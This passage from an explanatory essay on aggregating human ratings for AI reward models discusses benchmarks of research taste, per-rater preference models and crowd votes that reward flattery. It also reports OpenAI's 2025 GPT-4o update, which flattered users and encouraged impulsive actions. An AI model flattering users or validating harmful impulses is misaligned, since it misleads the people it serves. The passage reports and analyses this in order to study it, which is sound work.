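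They also tested whether discussion did more than averaging two people's scores would. Averaging each strong-confidence researcher's original scores with their partner's gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% after a real discussion. This suggests that discussion added something, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, so again the gap could easily be due to chance.

Stronger evidence comes from pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart. For strong-confidence judgements, agreement on these pairs was 46% before discussion (26 comparisons) and 83% after it (18 comparisons). Even if the comparisons were independent, 15 agreements out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 94%, but the rise from 46% would still be surprising if discussion had no effect. Large score gaps before discussion may often have come from misreadings that the partner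 then corrected.

Baig and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared proposals written for different prompts, which gave them far more pairs of proposals. Often nobody in the other pair of raters had scored both proposals, so they drew one person's score for each and compared them. Strong-confidence agreement after discussion was 64% on these pairs of proposals, and 79% when the scores were at least two points apart.

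The most likely explanation is that researchers become less sure when they hear a good objection, so those who are still sure after discussion tend to be the ones whose reasons held up. If so, it would make sense to ask people how confident they are after their views have been challenged rather than before. But stubborn researchers would also stay sure, and the averages above can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

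### Whose judgement the filters kept

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals if one researcher had strong confidence in both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs. The table shows who supplied the labels, with the number of judgements behind each agreement rate in brackets.

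| Researcher | Agreement with others, all solo judgements | Agreement with others, strong confidence after discussion | Gold labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 59% (38) | 62% (30) | 38 |
| R3 | 60% (53) | 100% (7) | 27 |
| R2 | 46% (36) | 62% (8) | 14 |
| R5 | 46% (26) | 75% (4) | 6 |
| R8 | 61% (23) | 75% (4) | 6 |
| R4 | 53% (37) | 67% (3) | 1 |
| R7 | 45% (37) | 50% (2) | 0 |
| R9 | 60% (30) | – | 0 |
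| R0 | 58% (12) | – | 0 |
| R6 | 47% (36) | – | 0 |

Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and R1 alone supplied 38. Before the limit on repeated proposals, R1's share was larger, at 110 of 166. Four researchers supplied none, including R9 and R0, who had agreed with their colleagues about as often as R1 had when each worked alone. R2 and R5, whose solo judgements matched other people's less than half the time, supplied 20 labels between them.

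The filters therefore selected for how researchers used the form as well as for any skill, because only those who reported strong confidence and spread their scores widely could supply labels. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of confident judgements. Someone who reports strong confidence on two prompts has scored six proposals, which make 15 pairs, while someone who does so on ten prompts has scored 30, which make 435. A careful researcher who rarely feels sure, or who scores nearly everything 2 or 3, would contribute almost no labels.

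R1's judgements also made up 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68% figure, and they agreed with other people's only slightly more often than R1's solo judgements had. The other six researchers with strong-confidence judgements agreed with the held-out researchers about 75% of the time, but on only 28 comparisons. The method therefore had the least visible effect for R1, who had the most influence on the benchmark.

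Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the gold labels, and use this as the human score on the benchmark. The estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were removed to enforce the limit on repeated proposals. It falls to 70% without the four most frequent proposals. A more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. These figures may all be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues justified the confidence and score-gap filters by the agreement those filters produced in the same data.

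On 16 pairs, most of the held-out comparisons went against the gold label. A majority vote would have reversed these labels, so the method does at least let a confident individual overrule others. Each of the 16 could be skilled dissent or a confident mistake. There is no way to tell which, because no later result shows which proposals would have led to good research. The labels on which everyone agreed can't be checked either, for the same reason.

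Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare the proposals in each pair on several qualities. The gold labels correlated moderately with the models' scores for novelty (0.36 to 0.51) but only weakly with their scores for importance (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers who supplied the labels may be better judges of importance than the models. Or the few who supplied most of the labels may have put unusual weight on originality, in which case a different set of confident researchers might have produced noticeably different labels.

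### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model summarise and classify 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | An agreed rule for weighing them |
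| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Showing them the paper |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewriting it |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | – |

Discussion is well suited to resolving misreadings and missing knowledge, which together account for about a quarter of the disagreements, because a skilled rater can point to the sentence or paper that the other person missed. It helps much less with the disagreements in the top two rows. In one case, a researcher preferred a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while their partner thought it unoriginal and mentioned earlier research. They agreed to differ, although the first researcher moved to a near tie. Neither had made an obvious mistake, so a filter that keeps only the comparisons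 raters agree on would discard a real difference of opinion about what makes research valuable.

The best AI model scored 60% on *TASTE*, and the benchmark's announcement concluded that models perform worse than human researchers. A reader on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their judgements while the models hadn't, and that human agreement was above chance only after discussion. One of the benchmark's creators confirmed both points and conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. But the creator argued that giving a model extra reasoning time was more principled than scripting a debate for it. The reader still thought that the conclusion should change.

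Another reader doubted that the researchers could form a considered opinion in about ten minutes per proposal. They had 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for a group of 15 proposals. The same reader thought the best model also had too little to work with, because it wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. If more time would have changed many of the researchers' minds, their low agreement is partly due to haste and is weaker evidence about whether some of them have better judgement than others.

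A third reader worried that AI companies could train models to score well on the benchmark and so improve their research judgement in general, not only on safety. The creator replied that gains on one hard-to-check task don't seem to transfer easily to others, though a large collection of such benchmarks might make transfer more likely.

### Reasons that others can check

Ines, the pharmacist, can show her skill most directly by explaining what is wrong with Response 2. Anyone can then check her reason, even if they would never have found the mistake themselves. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also relies on judging reasons, in this case about philosophical and other conceptual questions that have no accepted answer. It contains 951 critiques of written positions, each scored from 0 to 1 on overall quality and on six narrower qualities,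 such as clarity, correctness and how successfully it attacks its target.

They argue that people can assess an argument more reliably than the conclusion it supports. One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It states that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds convincing but fails, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise hides a moral claim, because Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

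The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. A hurried rater could easily do the same, and a group of hurried raters would outvote one careful rater. But two sentences are enough to explain why the critique is wrong, and a reader can see that the explanation is correct without knowing anything about who wrote it.

Cooper and colleagues call their raters experts but don't weight their ratings by reliability. Instead, their main ranking of AI models measures how well the models match one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other five raters covered between 25 and 211 each. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026) also scores models against a single reference rater from this dataset, using only the 747 critiques with complete ratings. If another rater sees something that Cooper missed and doesn't persuade her, a model that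 agrees with the other rater loses points.

There are some safeguards. Raters who differ widely on a critique discuss it, and anyone who overlooked a point can add a revised rating with an explanation. The original rating stays in the dataset, so later users can see the dissent. Cooper also rechecked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges.

To test how much discussion changes ratings, four of the raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more scored part of the set. They then talked for seven or eight hours over two meetings and spent some more time on written discussion. Their instructions were to change a rating because of an argument, not merely because others disagreed. The distance below is a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores, where 0 means the sets are identical.

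| Ratings | Distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, the best AI model tested | 0.169 |

The raters resolved all but three of their large disagreements. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea that people can judge arguments separately from conclusions. As in *TASTE*, many of the initial disagreements came from how people had read the text.

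The third and fourth rows matter because Cooper rechecked her ratings before she saw anyone else's. Rechecking alone reduced her distance from the group's final average by more than a third. A developer who can't hold long meetings might get some of the benefit by asking raters to recheck their own ratings.

The final agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because each rater's final rating is part of the average it is compared with, and the raters had spent hours talking to one another. *TASTE* checked against people from outside the discussion and found much less agreement. The tasks also differ, since judging whether a critique refutes a text is easier than predicting which research will be useful. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

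### When discussion helps a lone expert

Adjudication settles a disputed item by discussion, or by referring it to a more senior judge, instead of by vote. Its advantage is that one person with a good reason can prevail against the majority. In the lung ultrasound study, a doctor who alone noticed a faint sign would have been outvoted, but could have pointed to it on the screen in a discussion.

In a discussion, raters may give way to confidence, status or the majority. A developer can't detect this from how often they agree, as the hypothetical panel of one expert and four crowd raters shows. On subtle pairs, the expert is right 90% of the time and each crowd rater 35% of the time. Suppose that in one kind of discussion, the expert explains the error, and each mistaken crowd rater accepts a correct explanation half the time. In another, nobody examines the reasons, and the expert gives way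 half the time when at least three crowd raters disagree.

| Subtle pairs | Average agreement between two raters | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 48% | 41% |
| Crowd raters accept correct reasons half the time | 60% | 82% |
| The expert gives way half the time | 55% | 41% |

Agreement rises in both discussions, but only one improves the labels. The other leaves the majority's verdict unchanged and removes half of the expert's correct dissents from the record. The developer could tell the two apart by keeping the original ratings, as Cooper and colleagues do, and reading why people changed their minds. A rater who writes "I missed the line about cold remedies" had a good reason to switch, while one who writes "everyone else chose Response 2" was just deferring to the majority.

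It also helps to hold several separate discussions. One large meeting produces a single opinion, which may depend on who spoke first. Separate groups may make different mistakes, and the developer can then combine their conclusions. Baig and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, who found that combining the results of a few debates was more accurate than pooling a large crowd's answers. But the groups' errors are independent only if their members don't all start with the same false belief. If no group includes a pharmacist, all of them might approve the advice about cold remedies, even after discussing it.

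Discussion is expensive, so a developer would probably reserve it for disputed pairs. That would miss the pairs on which everyone is wrong, and those on which the only person who knew better was not on the panel.

### What happened afterwards

Later outcomes avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on what other raters think. A developer can check whether a forecast came true, whether a program passed its tests, or whether a tissue sample showed that a mole was cancerous. If Ben's unusual judgements keep turning out right and Carla's don't, the developer has good evidence that Ben is skilled, even if nobody could have explained the difference in advance.

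For research proposals, such evidence is slow and expensive to gather. The proposals in *TASTE* were for projects that would each take two people four months. Suppose one researcher picks the better of two proposals 70% of the time and another 55% of the time. Telling the two researchers apart with reasonable confidence would take about 80 pairs of proposals, if each pair had a clear result. Carrying out all 160 projects in those pairs would take more than 100 person-years.

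Outcomes can also mislead, because a good idea may fail when the team is inexperienced and a mediocre one may succeed by luck. Institutions also tend to carry out only the projects that most judges like, so a dissenter's favourite may never be tried. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that measure research judgement by citations, publication or experimental results. Of these, experimental results come closest to what a developer wants to know. Citations partly measure what other researchers find interesting, so using them makes popularity the standard again.

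Judgement could be tested more quickly using past research. A commenter on *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a LessWrong post about a similar benchmark, suggested going back to just after researchers published a defence against attacks on AI systems. The tester would ask a model or a person how best to defeat that defence, then compare the proposals with an attack that later worked. People could take part if they came from another field and didn't know the result. The tester would have to find suitable cases, but wouldn't have to wait years for the outcome.

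The test would favour people who think like those who happened to succeed, though a different approach might have worked just as well. People from another field may also lack the specialist knowledge that the test is supposed to detect. Old cases with known results are still a useful start for a developer hiring raters, provided that some of the results surprised most experts at the time. A rater who would have sided with those surprising results gives some evidence of being able to judge well when most experts are wrong, which agreement with colleagues can't show.

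## Modelling each rater separately

A developer can keep each rater's identity, train a model to predict how each rater would judge any response, and decide afterwards whose predictions to use. Suppose old cases with known results show that Ben judges medical answers better than his colleagues do. The developer can then use the model's predictions of Ben's judgements, including for pairs he never rated, which are probably most of them. With only one merged label per pair, the developer couldn't tell which judgements were Ben's. Reliability weights also depend on knowing who gave each rating, but they produce a single set of labels or scores, while this method keeps the raters' views separate until the developer needs a decision.

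### One output for each rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) applied an early version of this approach to hate speech. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each of which at least three of 18 raters had labelled as hateful or not. The model's shared part, the language model BERT, turned each post into 768 numbers, and 18 small output layers, one per rater, used those numbers to predict each rater's label. Every label trained both the shared part and the output layer of the rater who gave it, so the model could use what it learned from one rater when predicting another's labels.

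To compare this with ordinary training, the researchers took a majority vote of the 18 predictions and checked it against the majority of the real labels. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
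| 18 separate models, one per rater | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with 18 output layers | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Predicting each rater's label and then taking a vote works better than learning the majority label directly, probably in part because different raters saw different posts. Two posts with the same insult could get opposite majority labels because one went to stricter raters, and for a model trained without the raters' identities, that difference is noise. The separate models did worst because each was trained only on posts labelled by a single rater.

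The method needs a lot of ratings from each person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried it on Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions. Of these raters, 29 had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion, so their output layers had no positive examples of it to learn from. The model beat ordinary training on two of the six emotions with all 82 raters and on four with only the 53 most active raters, though the differences were small.

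### Predicting a jury

Most crowd raters judge far fewer than 1,000 items. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used data from 17,280 raters, who had mostly scored about 20 online comments each for toxicity, from 0 to 4. Its model learned a short list of numbers to represent each rater, instead of giving each one an output layer. It also learned lists for the groups the rater belonged to, such as gender and political affiliation. It combined these with the text of a comment to predict the rater's score, much as a streaming service predicts what a viewer will think of a film.

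| What the model knew | Average error in predicting one rater's score |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Less than a third of the improvement came from raters' demographic groups, so their individual habits mattered more. The improvement also varied by group. Compared with the model given only the comment, the full model reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

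The developer then describes a jury of, say, 12 people by their characteristics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury and takes the median of those averages. Because the description can change with the subject, a developer could ask what pharmacists would say about the accuracy of a painkiller answer and what ordinary users would say about its tone, without collecting a new dataset. Gordon and colleagues give a similar example, in which doctors disagree about a scan and the developer gives more weight to those with particular training. But they tested the method only on toxicity, and only on whether it predicted the raters' scores, not on whether the raters were right.

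### Asking the people a statement targets

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same ratings but automated the choice of jury. One part of their system predicts which group a comment might harm. Another predicts how individual members of that group would rate the comment, based on their demographics and their answers to a short survey about their online experiences.

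The system's average error in predicting the target group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Choosing the right group was harder. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the system chose exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for listening to members of the target group: a harmful statement affects them most, and they probably have the most relevant experience. The first reason resembles the authority model of rating, while the second is a claim about skill. Only the second would justify extending the method to questions about medicines, where a system could detect the topic and look up pharmacists' predicted ratings. The developer would need evidence that those pharmacists judge such answers better than other raters do.

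### Personal reward models

Newer work applies the same idea to reward models, usually so that a chatbot can suit each user. A common design, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build on, gives everyone the same few basic reward functions and gives each person their own weights:

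personal reward = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_K × φ_K

Each function φ scores a response on one aspect, such as conciseness or formality, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Training fits both the functions and the weights to people's choices.

Suppose one function measures accuracy and scores the correct painkiller answer 2 points above the dangerous one, while another measures friendliness and scores the dangerous answer 1 point higher. If Ines, the pharmacist, has a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on friendliness, her personal reward for the correct answer is higher by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she would choose it 75% of the time. Paul, who likes headings and a friendly tone, has a weight of 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on friendliness. His reward for the dangerous answer is higher by 0.7, so he would choose the correct one 33% of the time.

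This works only if one of the shared functions can detect the error. If hardly anyone's choices depended on medical mistakes, training may never produce such a function. And if every function scores the dangerous answer higher, so does every weighted average of them, including Ines's.

A person's weights are also hard to estimate because most people give little feedback. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for contradictions, participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate a range of plausible preferences for each person instead of a single value, and count uncertain predictions less in training. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, search for starting weights that need only a few adjustments to fit a new user. They also give more influence in training to the users whom the model predicts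 worst, because training for the best average result tends to neglect unusual people. This could help a lone expert, but it could also give more influence to careless raters, who are hard to predict too.

Both groups report that their methods predicted choices better than earlier methods did. But many of the users in such tests are artificial, and real people's preferences may be less orderly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one popular benchmark that simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions, and two others that construct preferences from separate measures of quality.

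General-purpose models could be much better at picking the response that suits a particular user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. The benchmark's oracle test, which estimates the best achievable score, gave an almost perfect result. A much smaller open reward model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66% and 75%, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

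### Removing a rater's scale habits

Some differences between raters come only from how they use the scale. Suppose Ines and Paul each score three answers about painkillers from 0 to 100.

| Answer | Ines | Paul | Ines, adjusted | Paul, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 50 | 80 | +1 | 0 |
| Friendly, with a dangerous mistake | 10 | 90 | −1 | +1 |
| Vague | 30 | 70 | 0 | −1 |

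Ines is so harsh that she gives her favourite answer fewer points than Paul gives his least favourite. If she had scored only the correct answer and he had scored only the vague one, the vague one would seem better by 20 points. To get the adjusted scores, the developer subtracts each rater's average (30 for Ines and 80 for Paul) and divides by the size of the steps between that rater's scores (20 for Ines and 10 for Paul). This removes the harshness and leniency but keeps each rater's order, so Ines still puts the dangerous answer last.

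The developer should estimate these habits from many answers. With only three answers, Ines's large steps could come from a strong reaction to a dangerous mistake, and dividing by 20 would remove some of the information about how strongly she reacted.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, uses the same two habits in the other direction. It starts from a shared reward model's score for a response and predicts the score that a particular rater would give:

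rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + error

The offset reflects how lenient the rater is, and the slope reflects how far the rater spreads out the scores. Raj first fits both to each rater's past ratings. A handful of ratings gives unreliable values, so the method then pulls each value towards the average for all raters:

estimate = ω × rater's own value + (1 − ω) × population average

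ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. V is the uncertainty in the rater's own value, and τ² measures how much raters really differ from one another. To estimate τ², Raj takes the variance of the raters' own values and subtracts the average V, because some of that variance is noise.

For the offset, V is roughly σ²/n, where σ is the typical error in one rating and n is the number of ratings. In PRISM, τ² was 115.7 and σ was 23.5, so a rater with six ratings has a V of 92 and an ω of 0.56. If Ines's own offset is 30 and the population average is 60, PEBS estimates hers as 0.56 × 30 + 0.44 × 60 = 43. With 20 ratings, ω rises to 0.81 and the estimate falls to 36. Slopes are harder to estimate, and the least certain ones in PRISM keep only about 20% of their own value.

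### What PEBS improved

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants, repeatedly holding back a fifth of each person's ratings and predicting them from the rest.

| Method | Typical error on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without a personal or shared correction | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Each rater's own slope and offset | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

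PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. The pull towards the average accounted for 0.4 percentage points of that, and treating raters separately accounted for the rest. When Raj held back whole conversations, which is a harder test, the reduction was 5.88%. P-GenRM, a more complex method that groups similar users, reduced the error by 8.13% on the same test.

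The pull towards the average matters most for raters who have given few ratings. PEBS did worse than the shared slope and offset at around three ratings per rater, but beat them once a rater had given five. Using each rater's own values without the pull took about 20 ratings to match the shared values.

However, PEBS doesn't help to predict which of two responses a rater will prefer. As long as a rater's slope is positive, a higher reward score gives a higher predicted rating, so PEBS keeps the shared reward model's order. Its accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the personal corrections. If the reward model puts the friendly but dangerous answer first, PEBS predicts that both Paul and Ines will too, however accurately it estimates Ines's harshness. More ratings would change this only if her slope became negative, which would mean that she generally preferred the responses that the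 reward model scored lower. One of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope.

The offset alone accounted for a reduction of 7.46%, and this gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. So PEBS mostly captures the tendency of some people to give higher scores than others. That is more useful to developers who collect scores than to those who collect preference pairs, where a rater's leniency cancels out. On MultiPref, which consists of such pairs, the gain was only 0.47%.

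### Why a rare expert's model resembles the crowd

PEBS estimates only two habits, but a more detailed model could also estimate how many points each rater takes off for a medical error. Suppose experts take off 40 points, everyone else takes off nothing, and ratings vary randomly as much as they do in PRISM. The table shows the deduction that partial pooling would estimate for an expert who rates some answers with medical errors and takes off exactly 40 points on average.

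| Answers with an error that the expert has rated | If 1% of raters are experts | If 20% of raters are experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 18.1 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 30.4 points |
| 50 | 23.7 points | 38.7 points |

With few ratings, the expert's own record is uncertain, so the estimate relies mainly on other people's ratings. It relies on them even more when experts are rare. If only 1% of raters are experts, raters hardly differ on average, so τ² is small (about 16, compared with 256 when 20% are experts). The method then treats an unusual rater as probably an ordinary rater who gave some odd ratings. This is sensible for most unusual raters, but it hides the expert's judgement, which the developer wants to keep. Raj acknowledges a related problem for underrepresented groups, whose members may have supplied fewer ratings, and recommends checking how the method affects them.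 PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters overall.

Part of the problem is the assumption that raters vary smoothly around one average. If the developer knew that there were two kinds of rater and that 1% were experts, a rater whose five ratings averaged 40 points off would be 93% likely to be an expert. The estimate would then be about 37 points instead of 5.4.

The developer could also pull each rater's estimate towards the average of a group, so that a pharmacist with few ratings is modelled more like other pharmacists. *Jury Learning* similarly learns from groups as well as individuals, though Gordon and colleagues warn that a model with little data about someone can rely too much on other people's ratings. The groups also have to be relevant. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and political views, and found that only gender was clearly associated with the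 offset, explaining less than 2% of the variation. Professional training might better predict who notices a dangerous dose.

### Privacy, and what to do without identities

A developer who models raters individually has to store a long record of each person's judgements, often along with sensitive details such as sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues tried to reduce the personal data needed, and found that a model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as one given full demographic details. But leaving out names doesn't make the data anonymous. More than 91% of the combinations of survey and demographic answers in their dataset belonged to a single rater, so someone who knew a few facts about a person might be able to find their ratings.

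Many preference datasets don't identify raters at all. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate how much people would disagree without knowing who they were. They had the language model Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and calculated:

margin = |votes for response 1 − 5| / 5

A vote of ten to zero gives a margin of 1, and a vote of five to five gives 0. During training, the margin was subtracted from the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If the gap is 1, the penalty is 0.69 on a unanimous pair but 0.31 on an evenly split one, so training pushes the scores further apart on pairs where people would probably agree.

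To test this, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The test was small, and it compared the predictions only with three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

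The margin also doesn't depend on which response the language model chose. If all ten of its votes go against the human rater, the margin is still 1, and training favours the human's choice more strongly. This would help when the rater is a pharmacist who noticed an error the language model missed, but it would equally reinforce a wrong click.

### Whose predictions to use

A developer who could model every rater perfectly would still have to choose which raters to use. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The juries included 2.9 times as many non-white people as the original pool of raters, and they changed an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. The changes tended to be on comments that the original raters had disagreed about.

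Seven of the moderators mentioned relevant experience or knowledge as a reason to give some groups more say, and six mentioned past harm or marginalisation. Both may be good reasons when moderating a community, but only the first is about skill. The software accepts any choice, and Gordon and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group or fill a jury with racists. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people it affects can object.

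The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For the painkiller pair, the developer might find that replacing two crowd raters with pharmacists would change the result. That would be a good reason to ask a real pharmacist, because a model that predicts Ines's choices from her past ratings may miss a new mistake that she would notice at once.

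## What models learn from pooled ratings and from expert ratings

If averaging and voting discard the judgement of raters like Ines, the pharmacist, models trained on the results should be worse. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice on the same ratings, combined differently each time, and have skilled judges compare the two versions blind. Most of the evidence is less direct. Some of it concerns what people prefer, which can only be used to predict what a model would learn, and some comes from a single product launch.

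### What a large public sample rewards

Prolific, which sells access to raters, runs an ongoing study called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two anonymous AI models about a subject they choose and then says which was better. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and the US had cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by June 2026. A developer might pool crowd ratings like these to train a reward model.

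AI judges scored the conversations on features such as how well the model achieved the user's goal, how much it flattered the user and how long its answers were. Prolific then found that votes for a more effective answer that didn't rely on length or flattery were 2.49 times as common as votes for a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

This suggests that crowds have better judgement than their critics assume, but the ratio seems to leave out most of the votes. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, while the gap between the two groups has narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. It attributes these changes to newer models being more alike in substance, so that more contests are decided on something else. If both figures are shares of all votes, the two groups together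 make up only about a quarter of votes, and the recent ratio is closer to 15 to 9, or 1.7 to 1.

The table shows how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. The percentages convert each ratio into the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal opponent when it is one standard deviation higher on that feature.

| Feature | All votes pooled | After controlling for model strength |
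|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Flattery | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Length | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

The pooled column mixes two effects. A flattering answer may win because people like flattery, or because it comes from a model that is better in other ways. For the last column, Prolific gave each model its own Bradley–Terry strength and measured how much flattery added to it. This adjustment removed about 60% of the pooled effect.

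A reward model trained on the pooled votes would therefore overvalue flattery. In the pooled figures, an answer that is one standard deviation less effective could make up the difference by being about 1.4 standard deviations more flattering. In the controlled figures, it would need to be about 2.2 standard deviations more flattering. A language model can probably learn to flatter more easily than it can learn to be more useful, so even the smaller bonus for flattery in the controlled figures could matter once training pushes for higher scores.

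The controlled figure, 1.12, also needs some caution. Prolific attributes the difference between 1.33 and 1.12 to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models lose more often, so flattery concentrated among them should make the pooled figure lower than the controlled one. The control could also remove too much, because if a model wins partly by flattering everyone, the method counts that advantage as strength and 1.12 understates the reward for flattery.

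Another weakness is that AI judges scored the features. Jha found on MultiPref that such judges tend to favour crowd ratings slightly, and a judge that misses a wrong dose would record a dangerous answer as an effective one. Some of the flattery could also result from the user's preference rather than cause it, because someone who likes a model may thank it warmly and get a warmer reply.

Two other HUMAINE findings are more relevant to expertise. Answers whose confidence matched the evidence did slightly worse than others (an odds ratio of 0.91), so people somewhat preferred unjustified certainty. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored highly on helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but mostly finished in the bottom half of the ranking. A pharmacist might well rank them higher, but this is a guess because HUMAINE has no expert votes to compare.

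The study also complicates Coyne's proposal to collect separate ratings for separate qualities. Participants chose an overall winner and rated four qualities, but a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings. They seem to have formed one general impression and largely repeated it. A developer who wants an independent judgement of accuracy may need to ask different people for it, as Coyne also suggested.

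Prolific did not train a model on these votes, and its data does not yet show newer models flattering more. A leaderboard would not reveal such a change if every model became more flattering at once. When Prolific removed the advantages of flattery, length and unjustified confidence from its ranking, the new order correlated with the old one at 0.99. HUMAINE is good evidence that votes like these reward those qualities, but only indirect evidence of how training on the votes changes a model.

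### When user approval outweighed expert doubts

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

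User approval influenced the launch as well as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. But some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was putting tests and user data ahead of the designers' judgement.

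However, none of the testers explicitly reported flattery during the hands-on tests, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A vague sense that something is wrong is much harder to act on than a specific correction, such as a pharmacist's note about a dose. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how much weight such doubts usually deserve. And because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

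The case does show that a company can know that skilled testers object and still follow the average user. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions are poor, even when the user data looks good.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. That is true of tone, but giving each user a personal reward model would not solve sycophancy. A user who enjoys praise would get more of it, and the model would also encourage the impulsive decisions that OpenAI was worried about.

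### A shared taste for the familiar

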